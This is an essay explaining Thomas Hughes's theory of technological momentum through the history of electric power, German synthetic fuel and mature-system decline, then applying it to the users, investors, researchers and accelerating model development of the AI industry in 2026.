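# Thomas Hughes's Technological Momentum and When AI Can Still Be Steered

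## What Hughes claimed and the dispute he was answering

Technological momentum is a theory of how the balance of influence between technology and society shifts as a technology grows. The American historian Thomas P. Hughes (1923–2014) developed it between 1969 and 1994, mostly from the history of electric power. He argued that society does most of the shaping while a technology is young. As machines, companies, laws and trained people accumulate around the technology, it increasingly shapes society and becomes harder, though never impossible, to redirect. Hughes drew his cases from industries such as electricity, chemicals and railways, so extending the theory to artificial intelligence is an inference. If AI does behave like the systems he studied, timing becomes the central question, because a decision that a government or company could carry out easily now may be much harder to carry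 out later.

According to the memorials in the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes*, Hughes took a degree in mechanical engineering at the University of Virginia in 1947, then went back for a doctorate in European history, with a dissertation on London's Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851. He helped found the society in the late 1950s and taught at the University of Pennsylvania from 1973. His engineering teacher Frederick Morse had insisted that a power plant must work as a unit, and that its designers should understand the social, financial and political setting in which it would run. Much of Hughes's later work seems to apply that lesson to history.

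In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, Hughes said that his model of technical reality was the electrical circuit. The parts of a circuit all act on one another at once, so it makes little sense to call one the cause and another the effect. Hughes used "technological system", or "sociotechnical system", to mean a set of machines, organisations, people, laws and knowledge that work together towards a goal. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) counted turbines, high-voltage grids, investment banks, regulatory agencies, university engineering departments and public opinion as components of the electric power system. System builders are the people who assemble these components. Thomas Edison was one, because he designed a whole scheme for providing light, of which the bulb was only a part.

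### Determinism and constructivism

Technological determinism is the view that technology causes social change and follows a course of its own. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. According to *Momentum*, a short note on Hughes's theory, the view predicts that developed societies will gradually come to resemble one another, because science is the same everywhere and so technology should be too.

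Hughes saw determinism throughout the news, in forecasts that computers would change working life or that nuclear weapons would keep the peace, but he did not think it baseless. He wrote several admiring pages about the historian Lynn White Jr., whose *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) he classed as determinist. In White's account, peasants who moved north from Italy met heavy, wet soil that called for a much heavier plough, pulled by eight oxen. Few peasants owned eight, so they pooled their animals, merged their holdings into large open fields and let a village council coordinate the work. The medieval manor grew out of these arrangements. White conceded that historians had found many exceptions, but where the pattern holds, a tool did reorganise a society, and a theory of technology has to allow for that.

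Determinism doesn't explain why a tool has the form it has. Hughes's favourite illustration was the steamboat. Robert Fulton had succeeded on the Hudson River with long, narrow, deep hulls and efficient low-pressure engines, and his partners set up a factory in Pittsburgh to build much the same boats for the Mississippi. By 1818 broad, shallow boats had displaced them. Local builders had chosen high-pressure engines that wasted fuel but weighed less, which suited a river full of sandbars and a valley with plenty of cheap wood. Geography shaped these designs, so the case shows little about society, but it does refute the idea that engineering has one best answer which everyone will eventually reach.

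Social constructivism fills that gap by holding that social groups and their interests decide what form a technology takes. Its standard example is the late nineteenth-century bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied. Women, elderly men, tourists and racing cyclists wanted different things from a bicycle, manufacturers built different machines for them, and the relative strength of the groups settled which machine survived. Hughes sided with the constructivists on this point. He edited the movement's founding volume of 1987 with Pinch and Bijker, and he added cases of his own. In the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, engineers from the company DuPont wanted to cool the plutonium reactors with gas, while the physicist Eugene Wigner, working from theory, recommended water. Wigner's choice won, but the engineers' "best way" had differed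 from the physicists' because their professional experience differed.

In his 1994 essay "Technological Momentum", which appeared in Smith's volume, Hughes argued that constructivism works well while several designs are still in play, but explains less once one of them has factories, lenders and a trained workforce behind it. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, a dissertation that follows the concept through Hughes's career, summarises the essay as saying that constructivism is most useful for young systems and that determinism better fits those with high momentum. In a review of the volume, *Does Technology Drive History?*, The Frailest Thing likewise interprets Hughes as finding both accounts inadequate but partly right.

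### From a technology to a system, 1969 to 1994

Hughes came to this middle position later. In his first article on momentum, in 1969, he asked why the German chemical firm Farben agreed in 1933 to make petrol from coal for the Nazi government. Part of his answer was the momentum of the process, hydrogenation. He called momentum "a compelling dynamic force usually ignored by historians". In this version the force belongs to a technology. Shields sees in the article a company driven forward by an autonomous power that it could not control, which is close to determinism. The historian Eugene Ferguson had read the article in much the same way in 1974.

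In *Networks of Power*, a history of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1930, Hughes (1983) now attributed momentum to the technological system. This moved the source of momentum from a chemical process, which has no interests, to a system that includes managers, bankers, professors and officials, who do. Other people can bargain with them, regulate them or outvote them. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of the book, describes the resulting claim as path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later ones much harder to reach but a broad range of outcomes stays open in the medium term.

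By 1987 Hughes was explicitly guarding against the older reading. He wrote in "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems" that large systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum", and that they only look autonomous from outside. But he kept some of the determinist's point. According to page-by-page reading notes on the essay in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, he wrote that a large system exerts a "soft determinism" on the groups and individuals around it. Shields notices that momentum comes last in this essay, although it was the dominant idea of the 1983 book, and wonders whether Hughes was playing down his most deterministic concept for a volume on social construction. The emphasis did shift, though Shields's explanation of the motive is a guess.

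The 1994 essay finally made time central to the argument. In Shields's account, Hughes called momentum "time dependent" and traced the history of EBASCO, an American holding company that controlled electric utilities in the 1920s. At first, outside forces shaped EBASCO more than it shaped them. As it gathered momentum the relation reversed, until only an event on the scale of the Great Depression could break its power. This is a stronger claim than the truism that technology and society influence each other, because it predicts that society's influence dominates first and the technology's later. A young system that nobody could redirect, or a huge old one that was easy to redirect, would be evidence against it.

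Hughes himself was drawn to both sides. In the American Heritage interview he said that he preferred to think of technology as something people do, and a little later that "there are few radical shifts and swerves in technology". In his theory he tried to keep both convictions by applying them to different stages of a system's life.

### The phases of a system

Hughes divided the life of a technological system into phases. The chapters of *Networks of Power* proceed from invention and development to the transfer of Edison's system abroad, the problems of growth, momentum, and finally the styles of particular cities and regions. The 1987 essay adds innovation, competition and consolidation.

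In the first phase, an inventor produces something that does not fit existing industries. During development, he and his associates give it the economic and political features it will need outside the workshop. Hughes thought the social construction of technology was easiest to see during development. Transfer means taking the system to another place and adapting it. During growth, electricity companies look for customers who use power at different hours, because that raises the load factor (the ratio of a station's average output to its maximum) and spreads the cost of the plant over more sales. Growth also produces what Hughes called reverse salients, parts of a system that lag behind and hold back the rest. One of Edison's was a lamp filament that burned out too soon. At this stage, inventions mostly repair and extend the existing system, and it gains momentum. Style is the local character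 a system acquires through adaptation. European cars of the 1950s were small partly because governments taxed horsepower and petrol was expensive, while American drivers had cheap fuel and no such tax.

According to the Fandom notes, Hughes wrote that the listed phases "overlap and backtrack", and that transfer can happen at any point in a system's history. A system can therefore be old in the country that invented it and still open to change in a country that is only now importing it.

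### Electricity in London and Chicago

Style is the clearest case of society shaping a system. Hughes's 1991 account compares Chicago and London in the early twentieth century. Chicago had a single consolidated electricity system, fed by several large steam-turbine stations, with a high load factor and cheap power. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which averaged little more than 5,000 kilowatts each. They ran 49 different types of supply system at 10 different frequencies, with 32 voltage levels for transmission and 24 for distribution. A Londoner could make toast, work in an office, walk home under street lamps and read in the evening on four different kinds of electricity. Costs were high, and Londoners used little electricity compared with people in American and German cities.

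Hughes checked whether British engineering was at fault, as a historian who looked only at machines would suspect, and found that it was not. British physics had great prestige, the newer universities taught electrical engineering at about the American and German level, and the London stations, though small, had a reputation for excellent design. Their engineers also bought American and German equipment when they wanted it.

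The difference came from Parliament, which from 1882 passed a series of acts on electricity supply that respected the boundaries of Britain's traditional local governments, the vestries, parishes and counties. A local authority could regulate or buy an electricity undertaking only if the undertaking stayed inside its territory. If the power station had been in one district and the transformers in another, neither authority would have had proper control of the business. The British valued local government and protected it, so supply stayed within the old borders, and each small area acquired its own stations and technical standards. The engineers' professional body, the Institution of Electrical Engineers, complained of "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin".

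The comparison of London and Chicago is unusually good evidence against determinism, which predicts that systems will converge. Technical knowledge was roughly equal in the two cities, yet their electrical systems came out very different. Both systems were actually built, whereas in the contest between direct and alternating current one has to imagine how the losing option might have developed. The economic interests of large customers also differed between the cities, as *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* points out, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. The same summary says that London's choice of a patchwork held back its industry while Chicago's output rose quickly.

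Spinuzzi (2004), reviewing *Networks of Power*, objects to how Hughes framed the comparison between Chicago and London. The book's chapter titles give Chicago "The Dominance of Technology" and London "The Primacy of Politics", as if politics had been absent from Chicago. But a large grid needs a government that lets it cross district lines, and that is as much a political fact as London's parishes were. If technology and politics cannot be separated, it is also unclear what it means for one to shape the other, whether early or late in a system's development.

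Hughes distinguished a system from its environment, by which he meant whatever influences the system without being under its control. He held that growing systems tend, in words that Shields quotes, to "incorporate the environment into the system, thereby eliminating sources of uncertainty". This offers an answer to the objection that his thesis treats technology and society as separate substances, though he did not present it as a reply. In these terms, the thesis is that people outside a young system can decide a great deal about it, and that a mature system has brought many of those people inside as employees, lenders or dependent customers. London's local authorities stayed outside, with their own legal powers, and kept their influence.

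### No date and no threshold

Hughes's thesis has no criterion for when a system becomes mature. He borrowed his language from physics but never gave momentum a unit, and in 1994 he declined to define it, preferring to work from examples. Shields tried to make the idea more exact but could only propose rating a system's momentum against comparable systems and its own past.

A system's age does not determine how hard it is to redirect, either. Decades after the first act of 1882, London had seventy working stations, and parish boundaries still governed how they grew. In the United States, by contrast, Hughes judged that EBASCO had become the stronger party within the 1920s. The two countries used broadly the same technology, but it became hard to redirect at different times.

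The thesis also risks being circular. If the only sign that a system has matured is that it resists change, then its maturity can't explain the resistance, and no evidence could count against the thesis. The thesis can guide decisions only if observers can detect momentum before anyone tries to change the system's course, for example from money already spent on equipment that has no other use.

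## How a technological system gains momentum and how it can lose it

In *Networks of Power* Hughes defined momentum using three quantities from mechanics. According to Shields, a system's mass is its machines, devices and other physical structures, its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is its goals. Hughes thought defining goals matters more for a young system, because an old one already has "an inertia of directed motion". By 1987 he counted organisations as part of the mass too. A power company's staff may well be as hard to shift as its turbines, but including organisations means momentum can have no unit, because nobody knows how to add a professional society to the price of a turbine.

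The analogy fails in other ways too. In physics, momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, so even a heavy body has none when it is at rest. Hughes considered large systems hard to redirect even after their growth had slowed, which is closer to what physicists call inertia, and he sometimes used the two words as synonyms. Growth can also make a system easier to redirect, which has no parallel in mechanics. If a power company will double its capacity in ten years, half the plant it will own by then has not been built yet, and a government can set rules for that half without scrapping any existing equipment.

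Unlike a moving body, an electricity company needs fuel, loans and customers every month to keep going. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) argue in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that continuity takes a "constant mobilization of resources" by the people who benefit from the existing system. The resistance Hughes described is therefore work that people do, and we can ask who does it and why.

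### Where the resistance comes from

A technological system gains momentum partly through the skills people develop in building it. In his 1994 essay, which Johnson reprints in *Technology and Society*, Hughes describes how American engineers learned to lay track, build bridges and dig tunnels for mainline railways. Professors at the new engineering schools turned this experience into textbooks and taught it to the next generation. When mainline building levelled off late in the nineteenth century, many of the engineers moved to elevated railways and subways in cities such as Chicago and New York, where they could use the same knowledge. The demand came from congested streets, but cities that wanted relief found a profession already trained to build railways.

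The effect of single-purpose equipment is easier to calculate. If an existing plant makes fuel for 10 marks a unit, 4 for building the plant and 6 for running it, and a new process would cost 8 to build and run, anyone starting from nothing would choose the new process. The owner of the old plant has already spent the 4 marks and cannot recover them, because the machinery has no other use, so the owner compares 6 with 8 and keeps the old process. Economists call such money sunk capital. The old process stays in use until the plant wears out or the new process costs less than 6. Hughes found the same reluctance while writing his biography of Elmer Sperry, an inventor of the gyrocompass. Sperry seldom found a manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to set up a company as well as invent a device.

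Firms, agencies and schools whose income depends on a system have a reason to defend it even if they own none of the equipment. Some system builders have used this deliberately. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project. From 1945 to 1947, while others expected disarmament, he enlarged the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, persuaded General Electric to operate the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and paid for new laboratories and university research. Hughes saw the same method in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme the Reagan administration started in 1983. Its contractors included large companies, universities and national laboratories, and some members of Congress represented districts that received the money.

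Momentum overlaps with path dependence, but it also involves organisations that profit from a system and try to extend it. *Momentum* connects path dependence with lost alternatives. Once Americans had built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport, the dense cities that buses and trolleys had served no longer existed, and that would be true even if nobody defended the car. The QWERTY keyboard, which *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* offers as an example of momentum, seems a better example of path dependence, since typists' habits are enough to preserve it. The two problems need different remedies. Money for retraining might win over the typists, but an organisation that stands to lose its position may resist even when somebody else pays for the changeover.

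### Petrol from coal

Hughes introduced the idea of momentum in 1969 with the case of hydrogenation, which began with a wartime shortage of nitrogen compounds. Germany, blockaded during the First World War, needed them for fertiliser and explosives. The chemical company BASF, later a member of the I.G. Farben group, could make them from nitrogen in the air with the recently introduced Haber-Bosch process, which uses high temperatures, high pressures and catalysts. BASF rapidly built large plants with extremely costly apparatus, including one at Leuna that opened in 1917.

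After the war, these plants could make more than the market could absorb. BASF's expensive equipment was partly idle, and its engineers, scientists and craftsmen had rare skills but too little to do. Carl Bosch, who had helped to invent the process and now chaired the managing board, looked for other products to make with high-pressure chemistry. The first was methanol, in 1923 according to BASF's company history page *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*. In the mid-1920s the management turned to petrol, which became BASF's largest research and development investment of the Weimar years.

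The idea came from outside the company, from Friedrich Bergius, a chemist in Hanover who had patented a way of turning coal into liquid fuel by adding hydrogen under high pressure. According to Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, Bergius had not investigated different catalysts and had carried out the whole conversion in one step, so he got relatively little petrol, and its quality was low. BASF's staff at Leuna fixed these problems in 1925 and 1926. Their work on ammonia and methanol had prepared them for this kind of problem. The first tank car of coal petrol left Leuna in 1927.

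Germany had plenty of coal and essentially no oil, which gave its managers a reason to choose coal apart from their idle capacity. *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries* says the United States switched early to petroleum as a raw material for chemicals because, unlike Germany, it had a domestic petroleum industry. German managers might have become interested in making petrol from coal even if the war had left them no spare plant.

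By late 1929 Leuna was producing about 70,000 tons of petrol a year, which disappointed Farben's executives. Output reached 100,000 tons by 1931, but the Depression had ruined the market. In December 1933, less than a year after Hitler became chancellor, Farben signed a contract to supply the government with synthetic petrol. In Hughes's account, the firm wanted above all to keep Leuna running, and the technology "hung heavily upon the corporation that developed it".

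Prosecutors later charged Farben officials with conspiracy on the basis of this contract, but the Nuremberg tribunal did not uphold the charge. Hughes wrote that he was not trying to refute the charge, only to shift the emphasis to momentum, and he left open the possibility that some officials had collaborated. He was right to be cautious, because the struggling plant explains why Farben's managers badly wanted a customer but not why they accepted this one. They could have closed Leuna and taken the loss. The steps from ammonia to methanol to petrol are better evidence for momentum, because each new product used skills and equipment left over from the previous one.

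The United States had a similar problem after the war but dealt with it very differently. It too had wanted its own nitrogen compounds, and the process it chose needed so much electricity that the government built a dam and power station at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. The war ended before the nitrogen works were finished. Henry Ford proposed an industrial complex along 75 miles of the river, but supporters of public power and rival private interests blocked the plan. In 1933 the dam became the first part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal project for electricity, flood control and soil reclamation in a poor region.

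Hughes told the story of Muscle Shoals to show how a large structure attracts plans that suit it. Comparing it with Leuna also shows that the structure determines little of a system's direction. Both plants outlived their wartime purpose, and politics then changed how they were used. In the same year, one government drew Leuna into rearmament while another used Muscle Shoals for regional development.

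### How mature systems change course

According to Sovacool and colleagues, Hughes thought that only massive contingencies such as war disrupt momentum. War is an awkward example because it also created the momentum at Leuna. Hughes later gave more varied examples in *American Genesis* (1989). As Shields summarises it, petrol shortages altered the design of cars, the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor set back nuclear power, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger sidetracked the crewed space programme.

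A shock rarely redirects a technological system by itself. In the essay that Johnson reprints, Hughes shows that the Great Depression broke EBASCO's power indirectly, by making new legislation possible. Investors in utility holding companies lost huge sums, the Roosevelt administration blamed the men who ran those companies, and the public turned against large private enterprise. Congress could then pass the Holding Company Act of 1935, which barred holding companies from combining utilities that were not physically contiguous. The law redirected the system by restricting ownership and required no new technology.

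A system can also lose momentum from within. American power utilities had grown by solving one reverse salient after another, but according to Shields, Hughes thought that difficult new ones weakened their momentum in the 1950s. Hughes later listed other troubles, including changes in the oil supply, the rise of environmental groups, and the declining effect of devices meant to make generating equipment more efficient. Utility managers had also wrongly assumed that nuclear reactors would fit easily into their established pattern of growth.

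Reformers who change only the machinery may achieve little. At the end of *Networks of Power*, Hughes warned that the technical parts of a system, changed on their own, may "snap back into their earlier shape", like charged particles in an electromagnetic field. He gave no example, but South African electricity, as Sovacool and colleagues describe it, comes close to one. Under a 2011 programme, the country procured more than 5,000 megawatts from 77 independent power projects, and the prices bid for solar and onshore wind fell by more than half in three years. But the state-owned monopoly Eskom still controlled most of the grid and delayed the agreements to buy the power. Cheap new technology had arrived, but the organisation in charge hadn't changed. In 2018 it was still uncertain which side would prevail.

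As a counterpart to the snap-back warning, Hughes wrote in his 1994 essay that a system with great momentum can change direction "if a variety of its components are subjected to the forces of change". His example was the American car after 1970. The 1973 oil embargo raised petrol prices, and buyers turned to compact imports, which put Detroit under competitive pressure. Meanwhile, environmentalists helped win pollution and mileage standards that the manufacturers had opposed, and engineers found ways to meet them.

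The example supports a narrower claim than the one Hughes drew from it. Cars became smaller, cleaner and more economical, but Americans went on depending on them. Refiners, carmakers, trade unions, makers of small petrol-driven equipment and devoted motorists rallied against major environmental initiatives in the Los Angeles region. Pressure on several components at once therefore changed cars, but a broad alliance still defended the way of life around them. Hughes gave no rule for how many components must be put under pressure.

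### Coal, railways and streetcars

Hughes's list of phases stops at momentum and style. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting add three more for mature systems. In reconfiguration, a system adapts while control over it stays mostly stable. In contestation, other groups challenge that control and the outcome is uncertain. In stagnation and decline, those in charge lose control and the service shrinks or deteriorates. Systems can move back and forth between these phases, and many never reach decline. For example, after a broken rail caused a fatal accident at Hatfield in October 2000, British railway staff found cracks at 1,850 sites within a week. The trains kept running, but the crisis led to a restructuring of the railway's finances and institutions.

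British coal declined over about eighty years from the 1930s. Supply shortages and the smog of 1952, which caused thousands of excess deaths, turned opinion against it. Clean air laws followed, then cheap imported oil, a government hostile to the miners, and the privatisation of electricity, after which gas displaced coal in power generation. Output fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015. The causes were economic, legal and political, which fits Hughes's remark about a variety of components.

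French railways carried more than 70 per cent of goods moved by land in the 1920s but less than 40 per cent by the 1970s, while road transport's share rose from about 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. The railways lost more than their share of traffic, since they also closed lines and lost users.

American streetcars declined faster. In 1914 they provided all public transport in American cities. By 1937 only 4 per cent of the cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, and half had only buses. Around 1915, after some streetcar companies had lost as much as half of their passengers, the companies used legal manoeuvres to put most jitneys, a kind of unlicensed taxi, out of business. They had no similar defence against comfortable buses or against private cars, whose number grew from 8.1 million in 1920 to 23.1 million in 1929.

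Sovacool and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often mature systems decline, though the authors judge that full decline is rare. In all three cases, a rival took over the work before or while the old system shrank. A society can apparently give up a system it depends on only when something else does the same job, and the replacement may gather momentum of its own, as the American car did.

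### Hindsight and distance

Momentum can be recognised without hindsight. Groves saw which commitments would make a weapons programme durable and set about creating them. A sceptic could still say that historians recognise momentum only in hindsight, because they know which systems lasted and can always find factories and interested parties behind the survivors. Hughes's own cases give this some support. Leading scientists of the Manhattan Project confidently expected production to end after a few bombs. The Strategic Defense Initiative had contractors, laboratories and supporters in Congress, but it still lost force when the Soviet threat disappeared.

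An observer can list such commitments in advance and forecast who will resist a change, but not how long they will resist or what shock may intervene. Shields's proposed rating is part of a "momentum profile", which also records the system's goals and the forces acting on it. In a 2007 trial profile of American air travel, he rated the industry's momentum as large but roughly constant, with fuel prices, health care costs and security rules working against it. Such a profile has an advantage over a judgment made afterwards because later events can contradict it.

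Thomas Misa raised a different problem in the volume that included Hughes's 1994 essay. He argued that historians who treat technology as a cause of historical change take a macro perspective, and that micro-level studies leave no room for such a cause. Momentum might then be a product of the historian's broad view. The hydrogenation case fits his argument rather well. Taking the broad view, Hughes could write that momentum "swept" BASF and Farben into the Nazi economy, but a closer look shows a series of decisions: Bosch and his colleagues chose to make methanol, then petrol, and Farben's managers then chose to sell to the Nazi regime.

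But those managers' choices were limited by the plant, workforce and large investment they had inherited. A historian who looks closely at the company can find all three in its accounts and payroll, but will not find momentum as a separate force pushing the company along. Misa's objection is therefore serious for Hughes's 1969 article, which relied on such a force, and much less serious for his later work, where momentum is mostly a name for what managers, engineers and investors have committed and stand to lose.

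## How much momentum AI had gained by late 2026

If momentum is mostly what people have committed and stand to lose, then estimating AI's momentum requires finding out who has committed what. A model such as GPT-6 is only one part of the system, as the bulb was in Edison's lighting system. The system also includes the chips that train and run models, the data centres that house the chips, the power supply, the companies that develop models, and the investors, customers, researchers and laws around them. The assessment that follows applies Hughes's ideas to this system, but neither he nor the sources on AI made it.

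### Users, customers and investors

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion at the end of September. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had reported more than 800 million for ChatGPT. The two counts may not cover the same products, but a fair estimate is that weekly users grew by about half in a year.

The number of users doesn't show how hard it would be for them to stop. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and over 50 million subscribers, so only about one user in eighteen was paying. The rest had invested little that they would lose by leaving. Someone who asked a chatbot for recipes could go back to a search engine right away.

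Businesses have committed more to AI than consumers have. They already supplied over 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected them to match consumers by the end of 2026. Some build OpenAI's models into their own software through programming interfaces. Traffic through these interfaces rose from 6 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute in October 2025 to more than 15 billion within months, while weekly users rose by only about an eighth. Existing customers were probably using AI more heavily, which matters more for momentum than new people trying it, because a company that has reorganised its work around a model has something to lose if it stops using AI. It can often switch to a rival's model, though, so it is more committed to AI than to OpenAI.

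The leading companies' positions were far from settled. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users only in late July 2026, seven months after OpenAI's target date, according to The Information. CTV News mentions increased competition. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Hughes placed competition before consolidation, so this rivalry suggests that AI was still a young system. But while competition makes each AI company easier to displace, it doesn't make AI easier to give up, because a customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic is still using AI. American streetcar companies, by contrast, lost their passengers to a different system.

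The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that Todd covers. At that last rate, seven-eighths of next year's revenue would be new. Governments and customers could still set conditions for most of that new business before anyone depended on it, just as they could for power stations that a utility had not yet built. They would have to act quickly, because the revenue also pays for more computing, which makes further growth possible.

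Investors are betting that the growth will continue. Palazzolo reported in *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* that OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could be the largest ever, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. These valuations depend on sales that the companies hope to make years from now. Farben's managers at Leuna needed customers for a plant they already had, whereas some of AI's investors are paying for plants that haven't been built. The Information reported that unbuilt data centres had weakened the data-centre company Nscale's case for a $35 billion listing.

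Funding that depends on expectations can disappear quickly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologists' example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. If enough investors doubted that AI companies could pay for their data centres, they would stop lending, which would make it harder for the companies to pay. But somebody could buy the finished data centres cheaply and run them as long as sales covered the running costs, so a crash would slow construction much more than it reduced existing use. Investors' losses might also change the politics, as they did with EBASCO. A stock-market listing gives more people a reason to defend an AI company while it prospers and to resent it if it fails.

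### Researchers and governments

Hughes observed that growing systems absorb parts of their environment, and AI companies have absorbed much of academic AI research. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that the kind of model behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but that by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models Stanford tracked. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago. In 2021 the United States government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. The spending and model figures date from several years ago, when today's companies were forming.

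The railway engineers' knowledge went into textbooks that anyone could study, but AI companies keep much of theirs secret. A government that wants to know whether a proposed rule is workable may find that most of the people who can answer work for the companies it would regulate.

The companies also have powerful allies. Jedlička traces a "tech-industrial complex" back to the military research that produced the internet, and to the public research money and tax relief that helped the computer industry in the 1990s and 2000s. People and firms that grew rich in the industry's boom later financed companies such as OpenAI. Banks, venture capitalists, research organisations and defence agencies now support the leading firms, and the American government regards them as important to its military strength. Chesterman writes that when governments have tried to apply existing competition and copyright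 law to technology companies, the companies' lawyers have left government lawyers "hopelessly outgunned". The alliance resembles the one that defended the car in Los Angeles, except that it includes national governments.

The alliance may not win. Jedlička mainly criticises scenarios in which AI gradually deprives people of control over the economy, culture and the state. He objects that every feedback loop in these scenarios reinforces the trend, as though nobody would notice and organise against it. Societies have usually reacted to new technology with coalitions, demands and conflict, and he expects AI's course to branch or even reverse. His argument is a useful warning against treating a list of AI's supporters as a forecast, although he does not estimate how strong the opposition will be.

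### How fast the models are improving

The best recent evidence on AI's velocity comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though it concerns only how fast one company's models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied training metrics, computing use, staff numbers, surveys and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

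Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that date. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

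*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI itself, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help competitors. Readers can partly check the benchmark trend but not the 80 per cent estimate.

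Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the change at all. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a pattern of one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, which the scores of internal models rule out. Even Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so the two growth rates add. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three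 times as fast for the total to double, since ½ + ½ becomes ½ + 1½. Better software requires both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. The figure has to be higher after several months, because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner, and Cotra settles on roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. Both numbers are very rough, but if they are anywhere near right, a laboratory that stopped using its own models would lose most of its effective research labour, which few companies would accept while their competitors kept using theirs.

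The engineers in Hughes's cases had to remove each reverse salient themselves, but AI models now help remove the obstacles to better models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

On September 12, during the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His call and METR's estimate don't establish that AI had escaped the control of its own system builders. Most of the year that METR measured was over when he made the call, and he was addressing the whole industry, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic tried to slow down and failed.

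### Old foundations, new models

The table covers these findings and the older industries AI relies on. The costs of reversal are rough judgements, since nobody has calculated them.

| Part of the system | What has been built up | How fast it grows | Who depends on it | What reversal would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip making | Factories and skills that predate current AI | Slowly, because factories take years to build | Almost every industry | Very high for the whole industry, lower for AI's share of its output |
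| Data centres | Large sites with specialised processors | As fast as finance, construction and power allow | AI companies, cloud customers, lenders | High for finished sites, low for sites not yet begun |
| Power supply | Power stations and grids, many of them decades old | Slowly | Everyone | Low for the grid, high for plant that serves a single data centre |
| AI companies and their models | Research methods, software and trained models | Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before | Business customers, researchers, staff | Low for replacing one model, very high for giving up AI in research |
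| Investors | Valuations of up to about $1.4 trillion for one company | Revenue growing about eightfold a year | Shareholders and lenders | High, and investors would pay first |
| Business customers | More than two million at OpenAI | Interface traffic up 2.5 times within months | Their staff and customers | Moderate, and rising as firms reorganise |
| Individual users | 1.2 billion a week at OpenAI | By about half in a year | Mostly the users themselves | Low for most |
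| Trained workers | About 70 per cent of new AI doctorates going to industry | Industry research posts up eightfold since 2006 | AI companies and universities | Moderate, because many of the skills suit other work |
| Laws | Rules for AI that are mostly recent | Unevenly between countries | Companies and the public | Low, because few organisations have adapted to them |

These parts differ in age, and AI gained momentum from the older ones. Edison's associates had to build generating stations and win over lenders before they could sell much light, whereas AI companies could rent computers from established cloud businesses, order chips from an established industry and draw power from an existing grid. ChatGPT was less than four years old in autumn 2026, but anyone who tries to restrict AI's supply of chips or electricity has to deal with companies that have had decades to accumulate capital,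 customers and political allies.

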